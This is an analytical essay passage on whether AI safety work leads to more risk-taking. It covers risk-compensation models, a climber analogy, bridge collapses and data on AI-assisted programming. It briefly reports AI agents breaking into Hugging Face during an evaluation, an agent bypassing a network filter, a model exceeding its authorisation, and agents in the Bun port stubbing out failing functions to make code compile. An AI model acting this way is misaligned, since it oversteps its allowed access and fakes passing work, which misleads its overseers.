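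A commenter on Trammell's post questioned one of the assumptions behind these results. In the formula, any *C* above zero carries some risk of catastrophe, but some uses of AI surely carry none. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. He also tried another survival formula, 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which risk builds up gradually from zero. With *k* at zero, the developer chooses *C* so that the chance of survival is always two thirds, so safety work again has no effect on it.

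A more important factor is whether the safety work helps large deployments more than small ones. Trammell recommends work that makes a moderately capable system safer without doing the same for a much more capable one that developers are holding back. For an ordinary company, the equivalent might be a checking tool that works well on small contracts but badly on large ones, which gives the company no reason to sign larger contracts.

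### A limit on how far people can go

The developer in the basic model can always gain by deploying more. In practice, larger systems eventually cost more than they bring in, even for a developer who ignores safety. So suppose *C* cannot exceed 9.

| Safety work *S* | Best *C*, no limit | Survival | Best *C*, limit of 9 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
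| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.37 | 9 | 0.91 |

The two developers behave identically until *S* reaches 10. After that, the developer with the limit cannot turn extra safety into extra capability, so the chance of survival rises, making it a U-shaped function of safety work. The rise is slow. *S* has to reach 18 before survival is as likely as it was at 2, and about 85 before the chance of survival reaches 90 percent. Trammell doubts that the turn is so sharp in reality. Someone close to the limit probably still gains a little from going further, so some compensation should persist.

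His example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough for many people to want it, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Airlines had little reason to give up that added safety, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money. A weakness of the example is that it measures the rise in risk by total crashes but the later fall by crashes per flight. As air traffic grows, total crashes can rise even while crashes per flight fall, and the case for a U shape requires both to fall.

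Trammell also uses the limit to explain why compensation might be strong in racing, weaker in ordinary driving and weaker still in flying. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, so fear of a crash keeps him well below the speed he would otherwise choose. Most motorists gain only a few minutes by speeding up. This fits the order of the three examples, but Trammell offers it as a conjecture and has not measured how far anyone is from a limit.

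By the same reasoning, whether better AI leads people to take more risk depends on whether distrust is limiting how they use it now. A hospital that doesn't trust AI with its pharmacy will probably use it more widely when it improves. A company that already has AI process every invoice it receives has no more invoices to give it, so fewer errors simply mean less damage.

Despite his model, Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial, because people are often near their limits and take time to react. Drivers need years to learn that their cars have become safer, and a developer may need months to build a more capable system, so safety improves in the meantime. The delay also makes compensation easy to miss early on.

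### When people misjudge the risk

People respond to how safe they feel, which may not match the actual danger. In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Building Speed recounts that car insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, and that road deaths were back at their old level within two years. The switch had hardly made the roads themselves safer. Drivers were probably more careful because the change alarmed them, and relaxed as they got used to it.

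Trammell warns against assuming that compensation depends on such misjudgments, since the fully informed developer in his model compensates by more than 100 percent. But misjudgments can still make the outcome much worse. A developer with *k* = 1 and a true safety level *S* of 2 should choose a *C* of 1, which gives a 0.61 chance of survival. If it believes that *S* is 4, it will choose a *C* of 3, and the chance of survival will fall to 0.22. A safety measure that impresses people without working therefore makes survival less likely. Conversely, if safety work raised *S* from 2 to 10 without the developer noticing, *C* would stay at 1 and the chance of survival would rise to 0.90.

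Overestimating safety seems the more common mistake. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review past disasters and conclude that organisations often systematically underestimate risk. One cause is the mistake in the safety-valve example, where engineers multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts and dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. People also discounted reports of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s, because they were overconfident in its design. These cases are not evidence of risk compensation, because nobody shows that a safety improvement prompted the extra risk. But they are a reason to doubt that a principal who takes on a bigger project has judged the AI's reliability correctly.

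### Whether AI developers are holding back

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people must be holding back a lot from what they would do if safety were no concern. The commenter saw little restraint among AI developers in 2024 and thought there might never be much. If developers are already going as fast as they can, which is the limit of 9 in the table, they can't respond to safety work by going faster, so the work reduces risk without that offset.

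Trammell largely agreed. He had suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more reliable by training it on people's ratings of its answers, might be making some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. But he thought safety concerns barely constrained developers at the time, and that this could well change once systems offered both enormous benefits and large risks. The commenter added that much technical safety work also helps developers learn how dangerous their systems are, which can increase their restraint rather than reduce it.

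OpenAI showed some restraint after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

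Anthropic did something similar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It launched another model on 22 September, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

OpenAI then paused training again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company would halt other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, and reported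 that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

Safety concerns therefore now constrain these companies to some degree. They stopped planned work, and OpenAI withheld a product that was weeks from release. But the commenter's condition was that developers hold back a lot. A two-week training pause delays a system without making it smaller, and both companies released new models within weeks of their August pauses. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of holding back, because OpenAI gave up a release instead of delaying it by a few days, though it had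 begun releasing the previous model less than a month before.

The pauses followed bad news about safety, so they are not themselves examples of risk compensation. They do fit Trammell's model, which implies that a developer should do less when its estimate of *S* falls. If the estimate falls from 10 to 5, the best *C* falls from 9 to 4. A developer that does less when its safeguards look weak might also do more when they look strong, though how much more is unknown. OpenAI's condition for resuming ties its training to its safeguards in this way. OpenAI would keep the safety gain from better safeguards if it used them to finish the run it had already planned, but it could lose some or all of that gain if it used them to justify a much larger run.

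The companies may have had other reasons to stop. Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the American consumer-protection regulator had been investigating both for weeks. A company that pauses to avoid legal trouble may restart when the investigators lose interest, whether or not its models have become safer. Its caution may also fade, as the Swedish motorists' did. Trammell's model also has only one developer, whereas these companies have rivals, and he expects competition to make risk compensation a greater worry.

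Developers may be cautious when their users are not. OpenAI can hold back a model because it fears what the model might do, while its customers expand their plans as fast as their money and staff allow. If only money and staff limit those customers, a more reliable AI will reduce the damage from their plans unless it also makes larger plans cheaper. But if distrust of the AI has been holding them back, better reliability removes their reason for caution.

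## Whether better safety only postpones failure to a larger scale

Trammell's developer does more because safety work has made doing more worthwhile. A safety measure could also increase damage even if nobody changes their behavior in response, if it delays a failure until AI is powerful enough to do more harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make this argument in *AI Safety*, using the example of a rock climber. The journal version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

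A climber four feet off the ground asks for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain she will eventually fall, with or without it. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her. Because the chalk will let her get higher before she falls, giving it to her would be irresponsible.

The version for AI has four premises:

- *Certain failure*: AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
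- *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- *Comparison*: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- *Common decency*: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Together the premises imply that we shouldn't provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant which premise they would give up. They say the argument doesn't apply to many ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

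### What follows a failure

Cappelen and colleagues give no numbers, but a simple example makes the argument easier to check. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of failing each year. A failure would do 1 unit of damage this year, 1.5 units next year, 2.25 the year after, and so on. If the yearly chance of failure is *q* and damage grows by a factor *g* each year, the expected damage of the first failure is

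*q* / (1 − *g*(1 − *q*))

provided that *g*(1 − *q*) is less than 1. With these numbers it comes to 2 units. If safety work cuts the yearly chance to 40 percent, it comes to 4 units, because the first failure tends to happen later, when AI is more powerful. Nobody in the example has taken a bigger risk because of the safety work.

The result changes if we count more than the first failure, or if development comes to an end.

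| What we count | 50% chance a year | 40% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, with no end to development | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Long-run average per year, if each failure sends AI back to its starting point | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total over ten years, if AI keeps improving after each failure | 56.7 | 45.3 |
| First failure, if development stops after three years | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Safety work raises the damage in the first two rows and lowers it in the last two. A climber who falls ends up on the ground, so a low fall spares her a high one. But after an AI accident, developers still have the same knowledge and chips, so a small failure this year does nothing to prevent a larger one next year unless people respond by giving up some capability, or at least by stopping.

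Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which an early disaster does not prevent later ones. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 instead of 2,000. But total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save the village.

They classify this reply as a form of *holism*, the view that we should judge safety by the whole history and not by one disaster, and say that holists reject the comparison premise. But holists agree that safety makes the first failure worse. The example instead contradicts the getting-worse premise, according to which a worse first failure means a worse world.

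They answer that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. A superintelligent AI might ignore people, much as people mostly ignore ants. Losing the village might also lead the town to protect itself. If it lowered the chance of both later attacks by just half a percentage point, it would save about 2,150 lives in expectation, slightly more than were lost in the village. The climb argument therefore works only if early accidents make later ones less likely, but the reduction can be small if the later ones would be vastly larger.

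### Whether accidents stop a technology

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes how preventing one disaster could lead to a larger one. In its hypothetical scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research.

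The historical evidence on whether serious harm stops a technology is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about 7 million, and neither has led to a general ban. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are common but persuade few people to support a ban. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, delayed some of OpenAI's training by weeks but led to no ban.

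Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred replied that mass unemployment from automation might be a more realistic trigger for a ban than a disaster. In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubted this, because the Luddites only delayed textile machinery and angry workers in America have little influence on policy in China. They added that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. They also said they don't support causing or allowing accidents, only making better use of those that happen.

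That mostly undermines the original advice to withhold the chalk, because someone who prevents as many accidents as they can and campaigns for a ban after the rest is still providing safety.

Another kind of holist argues that a serious first failure teaches people more than a mild one. A climber who breaks her ankle will rethink her approach, while one who bruises it may not. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes each climb worse, it makes a series of climbs worse too. The table shows that they are right if every failure sends AI back to its starting point. Better safety then raises average damage from 1 unit a year to 1.6, even though failures become rarer. If AI keeps improving after each failure, fewer failures mean less damage in total.

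They also consider the reply that AI's benefits could outweigh the disasters. They don't rule this out, but they regard it as a gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They accept the same reply for aviation. They write that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, and so to worse crashes, but that cheap travel is worth the occasional crash.

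### How certain failure is

Whether better safety only postpones failure depends largely on the period considered. If a 0.1 percent chance of failure remains every year, the chance of at least one failure is 3 percent over thirty years and 63 percent over a thousand. *AI Survival Stories* covers the next few thousand years, which is long enough for even tiny risks to add up.

Optimists reply that the yearly risk can keep falling. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19 percent. Expected damage shrinks only if the risk falls faster than the damage from a failure grows. Halving the risk every year is enough if that damage grows by half each year, but not if it triples.

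Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can stay ahead. One is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. They call these *bottlenecks* and conclude that reliability has a ceiling. This is a good reason to think that risk can't keep halving forever, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. If the risk levelled off at one in a million a year, the chance of failure over a thousand years would be only about 0.1 percent.

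They also argue that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve, as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the board, whereas damage needs no aim. This argument fits an AI that already controls great physical power, but most random mistakes do very little. For example, a garbled instruction to a laboratory robot is far more likely to ruin a sample than to start an epidemic.

Their last reason concerns using AI to make AI safer. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a short lapse could be enough for a disaster. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, so that a later lapse means a worse disaster. The argument is convincing if safety and danger are closely matched. But if safety's lead grows faster than the fluctuations do, lapses become rarer and may stop.

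The philosopher Leonard Dung, commenting on *AI Survival Stories*, suggested that well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who wrote the paper, accepted this as another route to survival and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. In their illustrations, the chance that AI destroys humanity ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 81 percent, depending on how optimistic one is. A failure that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than the end of humanity, but anyone who claims it is certain still has to explain why none of these routes would prevent it.

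### Softening the fall

*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail and try to limit the harm, as a crash pad does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think it won't do much against the largest disasters, because harm is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and deaths can't be undone at all.

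They add that mitigation could make some failures come earlier and others later. If damage grows at an increasing rate, the later failures add more damage than the earlier ones avoid. Suppose a failure in year *t* does *t*² units of damage. A certain failure in year 5 does 25 units, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but an expected damage of 41 units.

If someone fixes handles to the rock, the climber is less likely to fall, and when she does she can grab one to slow herself down. Cappelen and colleagues concede that this could be a great idea even if she falls from higher up. Their concession is important because many AI safety measures work the same way. For instance, restricting which computers an AI can reach makes some failures less likely and limits the damage from the rest. In the numerical example, halving the damage of every failure would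 cancel the increase from 2 units to 4.

### Telling the climber to come down

A commenter on the forum LessWrong who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that it overlooks the main safety measure people are calling for, which is to pause or halt AI development. Unlike chalk, a halt keeps the climber from getting any higher.

The objection holds for the analogy but doesn't refute the argument, which supports a halt. If we are sure that AI will fail and that failure gets worse as AI gets more powerful, we should want to stop early. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view, though they leave the details for later work. Their conclusion is therefore too broad when applied to "AI safety", and more plausible if limited to measures that only delay failure.

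Halting development also changes the value of those other measures. In the table, cutting the yearly chance from 50 to 40 percent reduces expected damage if development stops after three years, but makes almost no difference if it stops after four (1.37 units against 1.38). Cutting the chance to 10 percent reduces expected damage as long as development stops within six years. Safety work can therefore be useful if development stops early enough, even if it would be harmful were development to continue indefinitely.

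Getting everyone to stop building more capable AI is difficult. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that AI as weak as 2010's couldn't cause a catastrophe, but that nobody would accept a proposal to build nothing stronger because they would lose too much. *AI Survival Stories* adds that developers are in a race, so one that stops gives up the rewards while its rivals keep creating the risk.

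Another commenter observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align AI. Like the similar objection to Trammell's model, this weakens the case for risk compensation. But the comparison premise requires only that AI keeps improving during the extra time that safety work provides, whether or not developers respond to safety.

### Whether capable agents keep failing

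An essay on the same forum gives another reason to expect failures to continue. Its author argues that intelligence is mostly practical skill, which agents gain by trying things and failing. A more capable agent moves on to harder problems and fails again. A superintelligent AI might kill everyone by accident while attempting some new kind of physics, because existing knowledge wouldn't cover the attempt.

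Any agent that always works at the edge of its ability will keep failing, however good it gets. But whoever assigns its tasks can choose easier ones, and failing at a hard problem isn't always dangerous. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a serious gap that took about a year of extra work to fix, but it hurt nobody.

A commenter replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would make almost no mistakes, because it could simulate its actions first. It would fit a model of atoms to the evidence, then use that to simulate molecules, cells, people and finally the world. All atoms of one kind behave alike, so the agent would need to learn relatively few facts to build an enormous simulation. The commenter accepted that an agent can't safely simulate an AI smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building that AI, but said the agent would have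 time to wait and plan, since the universe will last a very long time.

Simulation would certainly remove many errors, but how many depends on what the agent includes. Simulating every atom in the world is far beyond any known computer, so an agent would have to simplify, and it could leave out something that matters. The essay's author also expected that an AI aware of this might become reluctant to attempt some of what people ask for. Bridge designers have faced the same problem for two centuries, since they must calculate whether a structure will stand before they build it.

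### Four bridges

The engineer Henry Petroski argued in several books, including *Design Paradigms* (1994), that success leads designers into failure. When a type of bridge works, engineers make each new one longer, lighter or more slender until one falls. He drew on *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), in which P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker studied four famous collapses about thirty years apart.

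| Bridge | Collapse | Type | Longest span | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | 98 feet | 5 |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron girders on tall piers | 245 feet | 59 to 75 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever | 1,800 feet | 75 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | 2,800 feet | 0 |

Sibly and Walker found that in each case a force that hardly mattered in smaller bridges became decisive in a larger one. By then, engineers had forgotten the assumptions behind their methods and the bridge sizes for which those assumptions held. Petroski thought a new generation of engineers took roughly thirty years to replace the one that remembered. He extended the series to 1970, when box-girder bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne, and suggested that another failure might come around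 2000. London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000 and closed within days because it swayed under pedestrians, though it didn't fall.

The thirty-year interval is weak evidence of a regular cycle because it rests on a few famous collapses, and choosing different ones could give different gaps. The explanation of how designers outgrow their methods has better support because we can check it against the engineering of a particular bridge.

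### Tacoma Narrows

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables. When a heavy vehicle crosses, the cables change shape and the deck sags under it, so nineteenth-century engineers often stiffened the deck with deep trusses. In the early twentieth century, engineers adopted *deflection theory*, which took into account that a cable under heavy tension resists changes of shape. The theory was more accurate than earlier methods, and it showed that long bridges needed much less stiffening against traffic than engineers had been giving them.

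Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on the theory, used it at Tacoma. State engineers had proposed trusses 25 feet deep. He replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge millions of dollars cheaper. The bridge needed only two lanes, so the deck was 39 feet wide. The main span was 350 times the deck's depth and 72 times its width. On the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier, those ratios were 168 and 47.

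Deep trusses had also kept decks from twisting in the wind, but Moisseiff's calculations did not account for that. They treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could withstand at much higher speeds than it ever met, and left out the effects of the deck's own movement. On 7 November 1940, four months after the opening, a fitting on one of the cables slipped in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, and the deck began to twist. The air flowing around the solid girders then pushed it further in whichever direction it was already turning. Each twist therefore drew more energy from the wind, and after about an hour the main span broke up. A simulation could have revealed this problem only if it included the moving deck and the air around it, not just traffic and a steady wind load.

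Like the climber's chalk, deflection theory was a real improvement that let engineers build longer spans before one failed. But the comparison supports only part of the climb argument. Tacoma Narrows had the longest span of the four bridges, yet its collapse killed a dog but no people, because the bridge moved for an hour before it fell, which gave people time to get off.

### Whether the harm grew, and how engineers learned

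Judging whether bridges as a whole did more harm as they grew would require a count of all collapses, including those of small bridges, not just these four. By common estimates, several dozen American bridges collapsed each year in the 1870s. Fatal collapses are now rare in the United States, although it has far more bridges and far more people crossing them, so total deaths have probably fallen. Meanwhile, the record span has grown to about 6,600 feet, at Çanakkale in Turkey, and wind hasn't brought down a major suspension bridge since Tacoma. In terms of the rebound condition, engineers gave up part of the safety gain by building longer spans but seem to have kept most of it.

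Engineers learned quickly from the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse. The bridge had bounced since it was built, so an engineering professor, Frederick Farquharson, was already testing models of it. Days before the collapse, he had proposed cutting holes in the girders or fitting wind deflectors. Investigators published a report within five months. Engineers added trusses to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which had similar girders, and the replacement bridge at Tacoma has open trusses 33 feet deep.

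A warning about the Quebec Bridge came in time but didn't prevent its collapse. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's weight. During construction, inspectors found that some of the steel members under compression were bending. On 29 August 1907 the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, telegraphed from New York to tell the steel company in Pennsylvania to add no more load. The order didn't reach the site, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 of the 86 men working on it. The attempt to halt loading failed because of a bottleneck of the kind Cappelen and colleagues describe.

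*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields never eliminate errors but stay safe by preserving ways to report, contest and recover from them. It recommends asking whether an AI system strengthens or weakens those abilities before counting faster work as progress. If a design office lets AI do calculations that its engineers once checked by hand, it may make fewer errors but lose the people who would have noticed those that remain.

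Bridge engineers also had advantages that AI users may lack. Bridges fall one at a time, so engineers can learn from one collapse how to save the others, whereas plans that rely on the same AI model can fail together. Years usually passed between record spans, while AI developers release new models within months. The number of people on a bridge also limits how many its collapse can kill, and the climb argument is strongest where the damage has no such limit. But a developer can correct or withdraw a model in days, whereas replacing the bridge at Tacoma took ten years.

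## What AI has changed in the number and size of projects

Software offers the best evidence on whether AI makes people more ambitious, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record every change they make. The evidence that programmers do more work with AI is strong. There is less evidence on whether they take on larger projects, and very little on whether they risk more.

### More work

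For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 staff sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from February and August. On average, respondents estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They used Claude in about 59 percent of their work, so roughly 16 percent of all their work was new.

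Much of the new work was small. Respondents mentioned interactive data dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and explorations that would have taken too long by hand. In the recorded sessions, 8.6 percent of tasks fixed minor annoyances that people usually put off, such as badly structured code. Failures in such work usually do little harm, and the extra tests may prevent some.

The 27 percent is a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose between ranges 20 points wide, so if Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the true figure could be from 17 to 37 percent. About half of the respondents answered a general call on the company's message channels, which probably attracted enthusiasts. The respondents were not anonymous, and they were judging a product that their employer sells.

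Records of actual output are more reliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted the *pull requests* opened by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program that colleagues can check before adding them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

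AI did not necessarily cause all of that growth. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods compare each developer only with people who had not yet started using AI. These give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company did not limit what developers could spend on AI.

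The typical pull request got larger, which suggests that developers didn't meet their managers' target just by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

AI tools increase the amount of code developers write far more than the number of products they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

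| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort at that stage, which means that extra code makes up very poorly for missing effort. To see how poorly, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two count equally, the standard formula for output at this elasticity is

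(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. These figures give code and effort equal weights as an illustration, but with any weights, people's time limits how many projects they can finish as long as they have to check and release the work. This slows the move to larger and riskier projects, though a company can remove the limit by letting AI do the checking as well.

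The same researchers looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest audience.

This is one of the few findings that bear on stakes, since an app without users can hurt almost nobody. If the harm from a faulty app is proportional to its number of users, new apps as a group put no more at stake than they did before. But the researchers estimated use from ratings and downloads. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as payroll systems, where a fault could do much more harm than in an unused app.

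### Larger work

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines between early 2025 and April 2026, and the share with 500 lines or more rose from 10 to 14 percent. But the number of files in each one hardly changed, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. The kind of work is more informative. The researchers' models imply 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The additional work was therefore not mainly routine maintenance, though a third of the pull requests had titles too vague to classify.

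Anthropic rated the difficulty of the tasks in its recorded sessions from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 in February 2025 to 3.8 in August. Claude's longest run of actions in a session without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while messages from people fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. New features rose from 14 to 37 percent of the tasks, and design or planning from 1 to 10 percent.

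These figures show that staff gave Claude harder tasks, but staff may not have taken on harder projects. An engineer who now has Claude write complicated software that she used to write herself has delegated more without becoming more ambitious. The percentages are also shares of all sessions, so they don't measure the total amount of each kind of work people did.

The interviews come closer to measuring ambition. A senior engineer at Anthropic said the tools were making junior colleagues "more bold" in choosing projects. Another engineer, who normally worked on back-end code, built a complex user interface and said he could not have done it alone. Others persisted with tasks they would once have abandoned, or changed databases they had been scared to touch. These are a few people's impressions, and nobody compared their projects with those of similar engineers who had no AI, but they suggest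 that some people now attempt more than they would have before.

Where people expand their work may matter as much as how much they expand it. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by about 44 percent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022. In older code, the gain was about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The older code included the core of the product, which dates from 2012. If customers depend most on that core, AI has expanded work least where a failure would be most harmful. However, the study did not measure how much depended on each part, and the newer code also used more modern technology, which may be easier for AI to work with.

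### Porting Bun in eleven days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a rewrite that he would not have attempted without AI. He created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to decide when to free memory. Mistakes in those decisions kept causing memory leaks and crashes. The Rust language prevents many such mistakes because its compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects the faulty code.

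Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year to translate it, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. "We never would've done that," he writes. With AI, he did it in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He therefore had better access than most people and a commercial reason to present the result favourably.

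Before attempting the whole program, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and had agents list when the program should free each piece of memory. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

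When he extended this to every file, the agents began interfering with each other's unsaved work within two minutes. He stopped that by restricting the commands they could use. Later he asked them to make the code compile, and they replaced some functions that caused errors with empty ones. He changed the instructions again and reran the work instead of repairing the code by hand. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, and at one point they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix.

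Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, were written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the new version. On the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. He merged the new code on 14 May, after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. The change added about a million lines. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the original and relied on the reviewing agents and the tests for the rest.

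After the merge, developers built on the Rust version, but users did not have to switch to it. The last Zig version remained the stable release until 20 August, when *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced its replacement. During those three months, people who had trouble with the Rust preview could go back to the stable version.

Many people were using the new code long before August, though, because Anthropic had included it in Claude Code from 17 June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy in July, found the names of 563 Rust files in it, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux and that barely anyone noticed the switch.

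The database company Prisma launched a trial version of its hosting service on the preview after testing both versions on the faults that had caused it trouble. In one test, a program repeatedly read the same file. On the Zig version, the program's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system shut it down. On the Rust version, memory use peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The Rust version also reconnected to databases after a pause, while the Zig version had got stuck. Prisma chose the Rust version because it judged the Zig version riskier for its customers, but it warned that people still needed to review the translation.

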